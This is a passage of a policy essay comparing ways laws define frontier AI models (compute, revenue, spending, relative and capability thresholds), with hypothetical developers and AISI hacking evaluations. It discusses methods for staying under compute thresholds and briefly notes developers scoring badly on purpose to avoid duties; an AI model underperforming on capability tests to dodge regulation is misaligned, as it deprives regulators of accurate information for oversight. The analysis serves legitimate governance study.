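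Even this count involves a lot of guesswork. Many developers no longer publish how much compute they used, so Epoch inferred it for several models from their benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For about eight of the 33, Epoch gave no figure and relied on how good the model was and how many chips the company had. Regulators can demand the real figures, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company was right to leave itself off the list.

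Neither the count nor the forecast gives the number of models the EU regulates. Both include models that companies may never offer in Europe, and a few on Epoch's list generate video and may not count as general-purpose models under the Act. But Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out some obscure ones, and neither figure includes modified versions that might count separately.

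The number of developers also grows more slowly than the number of models. Only 12 organisations made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI and Google made almost half of them. A regulator that reads one safety framework per company has much less work than one that reads a report on every model, so its workload need not rise in proportion if the number of models reaches the forecast 165.

The list still contains examples of over-inclusion, such as a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, trained with 1.1×10^25 operations, and Inflection-2, which a start-up released in 2023, at 1.0×10^25. A developer that trained a model like Inflection-2 today, with slightly more compute, would have to notify the Commission about a model years behind the frontier. Regulators would then have less time for the models that matter, and the developer would have to do paperwork for a danger it doesn't pose.

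### Capable models below the line

A fixed threshold can also miss a leading model, and this error is harder to see because no one has to report a model that falls below the threshold. The clearest example may be GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6×10^25 operations would put it under the American threshold. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which took about 5×10^26 operations, the largest total that Epoch AI knows of. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Grok 4 scored 147.4. On these estimates, Grok 4 would count as a frontier model in California and GPT-5 would not, even though GPT-5 was at least as capable and was trained with less than a seventh of the compute.

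Few people expected this. In 2024, Transformer had suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and GPT-5's, assuming the next model would be much larger. Each earlier GPT release had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. A legislator who had followed the advice and chosen 10^26 would have failed to cover GPT-5, the model the threshold was meant to capture.

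OpenAI would still have had some duties, because under the state laws one model above the threshold is enough to cover the company and its safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for new frontier models, and by Epoch's estimate GPT-5 would not have been one.

The gap is wider for followers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 less than six months after it, took an estimated 5.8×10^24 operations, a seventeenth of the American threshold and little more than half of the European one. Heim and Koessler had expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The best performance anyone can get from a given amount of compute may still be improving gradually, but the compute followers need to match a leader fell elevenfold within half a year.

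### Four ways round the count

Some of these savings are ordinary progress, but a developer could also choose its methods to keep the official total low. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four such methods. The paper covers the EU's rules, President Biden's executive order and the vetoed SB 1047, so some of the gaps it found have since closed.

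Fine-tuning is one of these. A developer could train a model to just under the line and then continue under another name. The executive order was silent on this, but recital 111 and SB 53 now include the later training. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that counting all of it would sweep in tens of thousands of small adaptations, so they looked for the smallest amount that makes a detectable difference. In well-known experiments on how performance depends on compute, a model's error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, and results varied by about 1% by chance. An improvement of 2% would therefore be a real one, and the compute needed for it is

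0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, or about 14% more. They rounded this up and proposed counting fine-tuning only when it adds more than 15%. The rule would have been simple to apply, although it assumes that fine-tuning works like more pre-training. A small amount of training on well-chosen examples can improve a particular skill far more than the formula suggests, and the skill might be a dangerous one.

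Developers can still use distillation to stay below a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can match a teacher model with up to ten times less compute, and they cite one student model that took fifty times less. They describe a developer that trains a large teacher, never sells it, and distils it into a smaller model that stays below the threshold. The state laws partly address this, because training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. The student would still need no transparency report. If the teacher belongs to another company, the laws do not cover the follower at all, because it has done no large training run of its own.

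The EU's rule is a little wider because recital 111 counts the generation of synthetic data. The operations used to generate a teacher model's answers therefore arguably count toward the student model's total, but the far larger number used to train the teacher don't seem to.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. Lawmakers could cover every model distilled from one above the threshold, or they could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They thought either would be manageable, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24. They also admit that this could change quickly, since distillation is cheap. A team of six at Microsoft made Orca, one of the distilled models they cite.

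The third method, model expansion, starts with a small trained model and adds new parameters to it, so that the larger model learns faster than it would from scratch. Experiments have found that this saves 20% to 76% of the computing power. The EU would probably add the two stages of training together, but the saving would still lower the developer's total. A developer that saved 76% could use 2.4×10^25 operations to train a model that would otherwise take 10^26.

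The last method moves computing from training to use. A reasoning model can use more operations on each answer, or the developer can have a model answer many times and pick the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing on each answer improves performance about as much as using 100 times more in training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26, and no law counts the extra computing used to answer. The possible savings in training computing are even greater in mathematics and programming.

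They doubt that many developers would do this to avoid regulation, because every answer would cost more and the product would be hard to sell to millions of people. That is a fair point about commercial products, but an attacker may need only one good answer. The long hacking attempts in AISI's tests cost between about $1 and $85 each, a trivial sum for a successful break-in. It's also hard to see how a training threshold could take this into account, since the user often decides how long the model works on a problem, and the developer of an open-weight model has no control over that.

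### New York's clause on distilled models

New York tried to close the distillation gap by including models distilled from frontier models in the RAISE Act as first enacted. The act also covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both the distillation clause and the cost floor with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. This made the definition simpler and the same in both states, but it removed the only part that took into account abilities a model gained from outside its own training run.

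The clause would have covered Cedar's model if Cedar had distilled it from Alder's, although the cost floor might still have exempted Cedar from the duties. It would not have been easy to enforce, because a regulator would have had to show that a model had been trained on another particular model's outputs, and followers have no reason to admit it. There is also no obvious point at which distillation begins, since the internet is full of AI-written text and almost any new model has learned something from older ones. A developer with Alder's records could show that somebody had collected millions of its model's answers, but a regulator with only the finished model would mostly have to guess, as Mowshowitz did with Kimi K3.

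The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticises current laws for burdening developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and for treating models with identical capabilities differently because one took less computing power to train.

### Tests of company size

The states' second fixed threshold is annual revenue. SB 53 sets it at $500 million for the previous calendar year, including the revenue of a developer's affiliates. New York and Illinois have copied this test, and the EU has no equivalent for these duties. In the three states, the threshold determines who must write and follow a safety framework, which is most of the substance of each law.

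Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and a safety team. It is easy to check, since companies already report it for tax, and counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the threshold by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. But it measures past sales, and AI companies can grow very quickly. A start-up that took in $200 million last year and takes in $2 billion this year still counts as small under SB 53 until January. So does a laboratory funded by investors that has no sales, however much it spends.

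The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would also measure spending. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds two tiers above it, both measured over the previous 36 months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the amounts, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains the duties. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

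| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

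The revenue test for the large tier is very low. The threshold is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, would have passed the $50 million mark twice over on its 2025 revenue alone. Whether a company falls in the large tier therefore depends mostly on its spending, which the bill defines as the cost of developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. A company doesn't have to include what it pays to run finished models for customers.

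Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had published an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft kept roughly the states' definition of a large developer but also required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all. The July bill removed that requirement from the lowest tier, so a company with little revenue but a large enough model would at least have to report on it. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier models, so its thresholds would largely replace theirs.

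Dollar thresholds go out of date for much the same reason as compute thresholds. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that spending was for serving customers and would not count under the bill, but a company at the frontier can now pass the three-year test for the very large tier in well under a year. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. A follower whose development spending grew that fast would move from the minimum for the large tier to the minimum for the very large tier in about 20 months, even if it stayed just as far behind the leaders.

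### The tests applied to Alder, Birch and Cedar

| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| US states: more than 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53: more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large | Not large | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act tiers | Very large | Large | Not covered |

Birch's position changes most, because SB 53 measures company size by revenue and the bill measures it mainly by AI spending. With $200 million in revenue, Birch has only the lighter duties under SB 53. It must publish a short report with its model and report serious incidents, but California cannot fine it for failing to do either. Under the bill, its $1.5 billion of AI spending makes it large. It would have to write a safety framework, follow it and pay for an audit every year, with penalties of up to $1 million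 per violation per day.

Birch's training compute only narrowly exceeds the American threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer that matched Birch's model five months later would need slightly less than 10^26 operations and would have no duties under that threshold. By the same formula, with ordinary progress, the compute needed to score 62 falls below the American threshold about fifteen months after Alder first reaches that score, and below the European threshold after about forty months. Distillation can make this happen sooner.

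Cedar's AI spending of $300 million would keep it out of the bill's upper tiers even if its model met the compute test. Because the model fails that test, it is not a frontier model under the bill's definition. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. This power would cover Alder's model but not Cedar's, although the two are equally capable.

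Only the EU's threshold includes Cedar, mainly because that threshold is so low. If Cedar had used computing power as sparingly as Moonshot, it would have fallen below that threshold too.

### Whether to regulate companies or models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for dropping the compute threshold and defining the frontier by company alone. It argues that many of the risks come from how a company works and not from any one finished model. A rule about a particular model may miss weak security, careless experiments, or the internal use of powerful models before anyone outside knows about them. The paper suggests basing the duties on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Because that spending covers every method a company uses, the test would not need redefining each time developers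 found a new way to improve their models.

A spending test would suit several of the duties in the state laws, because safety frameworks, security programmes and whistleblower protections apply to a company as a whole. It would also avoid the odd result with GPT-5, because a company that spends billions on AI would be covered however many operations it used to train its latest model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, questions thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its size. Company size is a poor indicator of a model's influence or risk, since a small company can build a very influential model and a large one may build only models that pose little risk.

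Legislators have answered half of this objection. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count a company as a large frontier developer only if it is large and has trained a model above 10^26, so a bank or a retailer with a modest AI programme would not qualify. But requiring both conditions makes the other half of the objection worse, because a small company with a capable model can now avoid the heavier duties through either its size or the model's low compute. The combined test also gives up what Ball and Ramakrishnan saw as the advantage of a company test. A developer could spend $20 billion on AI over three years and still have no duties under the bill if it never trained a model above the compute threshold.

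A law that covered companies passing *either* test would include the big spender with efficient methods and the small company with a very large model. It would still leave out Cedar, which is small by every measure in these laws except the EU's. Reaching a known level of capability costs less each year, so any threshold high enough to exempt small companies will eventually exempt some that can match what the leaders did earlier.

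## Definitions that compare a model with the leaders

A relative definition compares each model with the best models of its time, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed threshold does when models improve. As the leaders improve, the standard rises without anyone amending the law, so the group of regulated models can stay small. But a model can lose frontier status while remaining as capable and dangerous as before.

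### Four versions of the comparison

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund through membership fees, has the most exact version. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of high-risk capabilities. In symbols, a model M with score s(M) has the status at time t if

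s(M) > the highest score among other models widely deployed by t − 12 months

The Forum uses this definition to decide membership, so it creates no legal duties. The 12-month allowance deliberately extends the group beyond the state of the art to include more companies that can contribute to the Forum's work. A follower that exactly matches a leader after L months qualifies for 12 − L months, and one that takes a year or more never qualifies. At the typical lag of about six months, a follower would qualify for about six months.

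The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made promises only about models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This wording has no 12-month allowance. Taken literally, it covers only the best model and its equals, although the plural "models" suggests a group. The definition doesn't specify the group's size or who decides which models belong to it.

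The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". A model with high-impact capabilities counts as having systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties under the Act.

A comparison can also use training compute instead of test scores. Kumar and Manning describe a "frontier-connected threshold", which a regulator could set at a tenth of the largest training run so far:

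C(M) ≥ C_max / 10

In their example, the regulator looks up the largest run at the start of a three-month period and applies the resulting threshold to every model trained in that period. Their middle forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed such a threshold from 2025 to 2028, while the number added each year above the EU's fixed threshold would more than double. The 90% ranges are wide, from 6 models at the lowest to 35 at the highest.

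A simplified version of their calculation shows why the forecast stays flat. Models above the line use about 90% of each year's training compute. If the largest model uses a share s of that compute, and the average model above the line is a fraction f of the largest one's size, the number of models is

n ≈ 0.9 / (s × f)

With s at 0.16, a typical value in their forecast, and f at 0.4, n is about 14. The industry's total compute does not appear in the formula, so growth in compute alone doesn't change the count. The flat forecast therefore depends on developers continuing to divide compute between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Even in those years the count varied, with 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data.

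This rule would have handled GPT-5 better than the American threshold does. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4's training run would have set the rule's threshold at 5×10^25 operations in mid-2025, and GPT-5 would have been just above it, but Kimi K2.5 would still have been far below.

### The argument from novelty

The main argument for a relative definition is that the risks of a new kind of model are hard to predict, because nobody fully knows what it can do. Only the most advanced models are new in this sense, since a model that matches an older one has abilities people have already seen. The special duties should therefore apply only to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official questions and answers, makes part of this argument when it warns that the most advanced models at any given time may pose novel risks.

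There is good evidence that new models are hard to predict. For example, closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release, or once other companies start using it. But this uncertainty shrinks as people study and use a model, and a rival's release of a better one doesn't reduce it. A model that few people have examined may still be poorly understood when it is well behind the frontier.

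The claim that only the most advanced models are novel is harder to defend. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) compares a relative definition with the US Food and Drug Administration's treatment of generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if the manufacturer shows they are similar enough to an approved drug. By analogy, a follower whose model resembles a well-studied one could skip some testing.

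The analogy is helpful, but a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, while two models with the same score may work very differently internally. Kimi K3's hacking skills were uneven, and another follower could have a dangerous skill that the older leader lacked. The capability is also new to the follower's staff. Birch has never had to secure or monitor a model that scores 62, even if Alder has done so for nine months.

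Even if only the leaders' models were novel, some of the special duties could still apply to other developers. Novelty is a good reason for duties to investigate but has much less to do with duties to safeguard. If Alder's tests show that its first model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the danger is then known, but Alder still needs filters to block that help, and so does Birch.

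Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that some models become riskier with age. Companies build them into many products and attackers learn their weaknesses, while their developers move staff and attention to newer models and fix fewer of the older models' flaws. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, similarly argues that a biased model's risk to society depends on how widely people use it.

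The point about neglect is plausible, although developers can also withdraw an old model when they release its successor. Some of the harms Hacker and colleagues have in mind, such as large-scale discrimination and disinformation, also differ from the mass casualties that the American state laws focus on. But they usefully distinguish the risk itself from the choice of which models to regulate. Lawmakers may have good practical reasons to regulate only the most advanced models, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement. The AI Act goes beyond that by defining systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which implies that models without those capabilities can't pose it.

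Another reason the European Commission gives for letting the group change is that society may adapt to more advanced models. If defenders spend nine months using Alder's first model to find and fix software flaws, attackers using Birch's equally capable model will have fewer left to exploit. That would be a sound reason to relax some duties, but a relative definition relaxes them when somebody releases a better model, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws.

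### When the best model is private

Leaders may have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a relative definition has to specify whether unreleased models count. The Forum compares a model only with others that are widely deployed. The Seoul wording could include unreleased models. The European text probably leaves them out, because Article 3 excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

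Suppose Alder finishes its second model at month 12 but lets only its own staff use it. If private models don't count, 62 is still the best score, so Birch keeps its status under a "match or exceed" test and Cedar gains it at month 15. If private models do count, the standard rises to 80 and neither developer qualifies. Birch would then lose its duties because of a model it cannot test and may not know exists.

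Comparing only public models is more practical, and it keeps duties on followers when the leader keeps its best model private. But it could leave that private model without duties, even though it is the most capable. The American state laws avoid this gap because their compute threshold also counts unreleased models.

### Knowing the answer before training

A company about to train a model needs to know which rules will apply. Under a relative definition, which rules apply depends on how capable the model turns out to be and what rivals release in the meantime. In American law, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier, an agency's regulations must be concrete enough to give notice to the people they bind. The words "most advanced" alone would give a developer very little notice.

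Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a way to make the European test concrete. A regulator would choose a varied set of benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming, and combine a model's results into one score:

S(M) = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Each b is a model's result on one benchmark, and each w is the weight given to that result. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of results that best account for the differences between models. Earlier research found that three such combinations accounted for 97% of the variation. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its score reached a threshold based on a reference model. To save effort, a developer could stop testing once its model did badly enough on an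 individual benchmark.

They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration and left the real choice to the regulator. They also recommended updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the models every six months. Between updates, a developer would know exactly what score its model had to stay below, but not whether an unfinished model would stay below it, because predicting capabilities from the size of a training run "is still elusive", as they put it. They also proposed measures against developers scoring badly on purpose to avoid the duties. Because the test measures general ability, a regulator could not use it to identify which particular attacks a model could carry out.

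Kumar and Manning's rule gives developers much more certainty, because they can plan their training compute. The threshold is tied to the largest training run to date, so it can only rise. A developer that plans a run below the threshold can therefore be sure of finishing below it if it sticks to the plan. Like any compute test, though, the rule can miss a follower that uses compute more efficiently.

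### Two readings of "most advanced" in Europe

The AI Act does not specify the date on which a model has to be among the most advanced. Under a moving reading, the group changes with the market, which Hacker and colleagues illustrate with the top five models on a public leaderboard at any given time. They prefer a pinned reading, in which the standard is either the best models of a set date, such as August 2024, when the Act came into force, or a level of capability that stays roughly constant.

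Their main objection to the moving reading is that a competitor's release could end a developer's duties. They argue that GPT-4o might lose its status within months, even though it had the same users and the same potential for harm. Companies could not plan for duties that depended on when their rivals released new models. A developer's own release could have the same effect, so Alder's second model would end the special duties for its first.

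The pinned reading has a precedent in an earlier version of California's SB 1047, which used the performance of 2024 models as its standard until legislators removed that test. A pinned standard would keep followers in the group for as long as they matched it, but it would also cover a rapidly growing number of models. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so by late 2025 the August 2024 standard would have covered models that people run at home. Many of those are probably harmless, because a date has no particular connection with danger. Hacker and colleagues would let the standard rise slightly over time, but each increase would remove some models from the group for reasons unrelated to their risk.

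The European Commission adopts the moving reading in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). It expects the required level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, rather than stay at "a fixed level of capabilities". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning, but the wording of the Act seems to support the Commission. The definition contains no date, and *Article 51* provides for changing the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

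It is less clear that a rival's release can end duties that already apply. The guidelines require a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, and they discuss whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". In the European Commission's text of Article 52, the formal procedure for later reassessment applies only to models that the Commission has individually designated. A developer whose model qualified in the ordinary way has no equivalent procedure for asking that its model be reclassified. It could argue that its model no longer has high-impact capabilities and so no longer meets the definition. But the Commission could reply that the model qualified at the relevant time, and the text gives some support to each position.

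### How a developer can rebut the presumption

Crossing the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and in practice European developers first encounter the relative test as a way to rebut that presumption. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts, so they may have to notify it before the model exists.

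The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception. The most direct argument is that the model does not, or will not, match the most advanced ones. The developer must supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, training data and methods. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission then considers everything that bears on the model's capabilities, including how far its training compute exceeds the threshold.

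The Commission's position is that a highly capable model still poses systemic risks even if it has safeguards such as filters, and that its developer has to keep assessing and reducing those risks. The filters can count towards meeting these duties but cannot remove them. This seems right, since a developer that escaped its duties because of its filters would no longer have to maintain the filters.

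The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it intends to reject them, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear its response. If it accepts them, the model loses its status when the Commission informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

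Hacker and colleagues object that reading "most advanced" as a moving standard makes the compute threshold almost pointless. A model could cross the threshold and immediately escape its consequences because many better models already exist, so the vague test of being "most advanced" would decide which models are covered. This overstates the problem, because developers who cross the threshold must still come forward and prove their case. But the number of such cases is likely to grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the figure.

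### The relative tests applied to Alder, Birch and Cedar

The table shows when each model scoring 62 has frontier status. The European rows leave out the compute presumption, and in them "most advanced" means the top score.

| Test | Alder's first model | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Months 0 to 21 | Months 9 to 12 | Never |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | From month 0 until a run passes 4×10^27 | Months 9 to 12 | Never |
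| EU, moving reading | Months 0 to 12 | Months 9 to 12 | Never |
| EU, pinned to month 0 | From month 0 | From month 9 | From month 15 |

Under the Forum's test, Birch loses its status at month 12 because Alder's equally good model has then been on the market for a year. Alder's first model keeps the status nine months longer, until Birch's model turns one year old at month 21, because the test compares a model only with *other* models. Small differences in score also matter a great deal. If Birch had scored 63, it would have stayed ahead of every year-old model until month 24, when Alder's second model reaches that age, and would have had the status for fifteen months instead of three.

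When Birch releases its model, which used 1.5×10^26 operations, the compute rule's threshold is 4×10^25. At month 12, Alder's second training run raises the threshold to 2×10^26, and Birch falls below it. This assumes that the regulator also applies each new threshold to existing models. Kumar and Manning describe the rule only for new models. If Birch's duties continued after its release, the rule would treat Birch much more like a fixed threshold would.

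All three developers used more than 10^25 operations, so in Europe each would have to notify the Commission. Cedar's best chance would be to argue that its score of 62 is well below the leading score of 80, but whether it can do so depends on when it sends its notice, even though its finished model would be the same. If it starts training in month 13, Alder's second model is already out, and Cedar can show that it is aiming well below the frontier. If it starts in month 11, the best public score is still 62, and Cedar's own forecast shows that it expects to match that score.

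All the models in the table score above the danger mark of 60 from the day of their release. Only the pinned reading covers them all from then on, because of the date used in the example. If legislators had pinned the standard a month before Alder's first release, it would have been 45 and would have covered many harmless models. If they had pinned it at month 12, it would have been 80 and would have covered none of these three dangerous models.

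## Definitions based on dangerous capabilities

With a capability-based definition, legislators would write the example's danger mark of 60 into law, instead of the best score on an arbitrary date. Alder's next release would not change it. But legislators would have to describe the danger precisely enough for someone to test for it, and the tests can go wrong in several ways.

### How companies describe a dangerous capability

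Companies have more experience with capability thresholds than legislators do. In the Seoul commitments, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further precautions. Most safety frameworks now express these thresholds as capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Setting a maximum probability for a given harm would be more direct, and aviation regulators do this for catastrophic failures per flight hour. But those regulators have long accident records, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

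In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed on which capabilities matter: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously. The researchers object that this list leaves out slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination.

For biology, the Forum gives the example of a system that can provide "clear instructions about how to synthesize highly lethal and transmissible pathogens". It's only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on each word:

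- "Clear instructions" leaves open who has to be able to follow them. President Biden's 2023 order asked whether a model made weapons substantially easier for non-experts to build, while SB 53 asks whether the help is expert-level. A tester could check the first by giving novices laboratory tasks with and without the model, and the second by having specialists grade its answers. A model could pass one test and fail the other.
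- "Synthesize" covers making the pathogen but not obtaining the materials or releasing the result.
- "Highly lethal *and* transmissible" requires both. Anthrax is lethal but does not spread from person to person, so help with anthrax would fall outside.

The Forum also defines these thresholds by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", so a tester has to switch off any filters first.

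### OpenAI's threshold for hacking

OpenAI has a more exact threshold, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model can reach it in either of two ways, one described in the first four rows of the table and the other in the last three.

| Words | What they require |
|---|---|
| "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" | The model finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and turns it into a working attack |
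| "of all severity levels" | These include the worst kind, such as taking over the victim's machine |
| "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | One success is not enough, and neither is a practice network or a badly protected company |
| "without human intervention" | Helping a skilled hacker does not count, however much it helps |
| "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" | The model plans and completes a whole attack, and the plan is new |
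| "against hardened targets" | The target is well protected |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | The user states the aim and nothing more |

This is a very high threshold. Criminals who attack hospitals and small companies seldom need to defeat hardened systems, so a law meant to stop them would need a lower one. "Many" and "hardened" have no agreed measure. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "Elite". AISI later found that the model could take over a hardened practice network every time. Irregular's result bears mostly on the first route to "Critical" and AISI's on the second, so the two are compatible, and either route is enough for a model to qualify.

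OpenAI's way of handling doubt about a model's capabilities would be useful in a law. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security without waiting for a firm answer. It later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A law based on this approach would treat a model as dangerous once its results came close to the threshold, unless the developer could show otherwise. It would cover some harmless models, but developers could not escape their duties by producing inconclusive test results.

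### Why the duties do not expire

Under a relative definition, Birch has duties for three months and Cedar has none, because Alder has advanced the frontier. Under a capability-based definition, each developer has duties as soon as its model has the dangerous capability, and keeps them. Nobody has to work out who the leader is, and a leader's decision to keep its best model private doesn't change anyone else's duties.

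Careless wording can exclude followers from a capability-based definition. The Forum describes an outcome-based threshold, which depends on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophe. Alder's first model might meet it, but Birch's equally capable model could not, because Alder's would already be on sale. Comparative words such as "substantially easier" have the same effect if the comparison includes rival models. Raman and colleagues recommend judging any increase in risk against an appropriate base case. Followers are covered if the base case is what people could do without any AI model, but mostly aren't if it is whatever is on the market.

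If the capability threshold stays fixed, the group of developers it covers can only grow. Who has a capability is a separate question from whether every duty is still worth imposing once that capability is common.

### Two recent proposals

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of frontier developers. They define the frontier by capability, which they consider more closely related to risk than compute or spending. But their definition is still relative, since it covers general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. They limit their framework to closed models because auditors of open-weight models face different problems.

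It is unclear when the year starts. Birch is covered from month 9 until month 12 if the year runs from the day Alder first reached 62, or until month 24 if it runs from the day Alder surpassed 62. Cedar is outside the framework either way because its weights are open.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on particular kinds of data could be dangerous in one field and still do badly on general benchmarks. They suggest that auditors might use one threshold for general ability and others for specific risks, and that meeting any one of them would be enough.

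In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed a federal law directing CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, in consultation with companies, and to update it regularly. CAISI is a sensible choice because it already tests leading models and keeps some of its tests private. Private tests make it harder for a developer to know whether the definition covers it, so CAISI would probably have to publish the thresholds and some sample tasks while keeping the rest secret.

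The proposal calls for a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a category that stays "focused on the relatively small number of models" that warrant exceptional regulation. These aims will conflict once a dozen followers reach a dangerous capability, because CAISI could then keep the group small only by raising the threshold above a capability it had already judged dangerous.

### How quickly developers passed one hacking test

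AISI's results from 2026 show how fast such a group can grow. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

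If a legislature had made that test its legal threshold, at least five models would have met it by 23 July. Four closed models on public release had passed, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also passed, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it released them. An open-weight model had therefore passed the April test within about four months.

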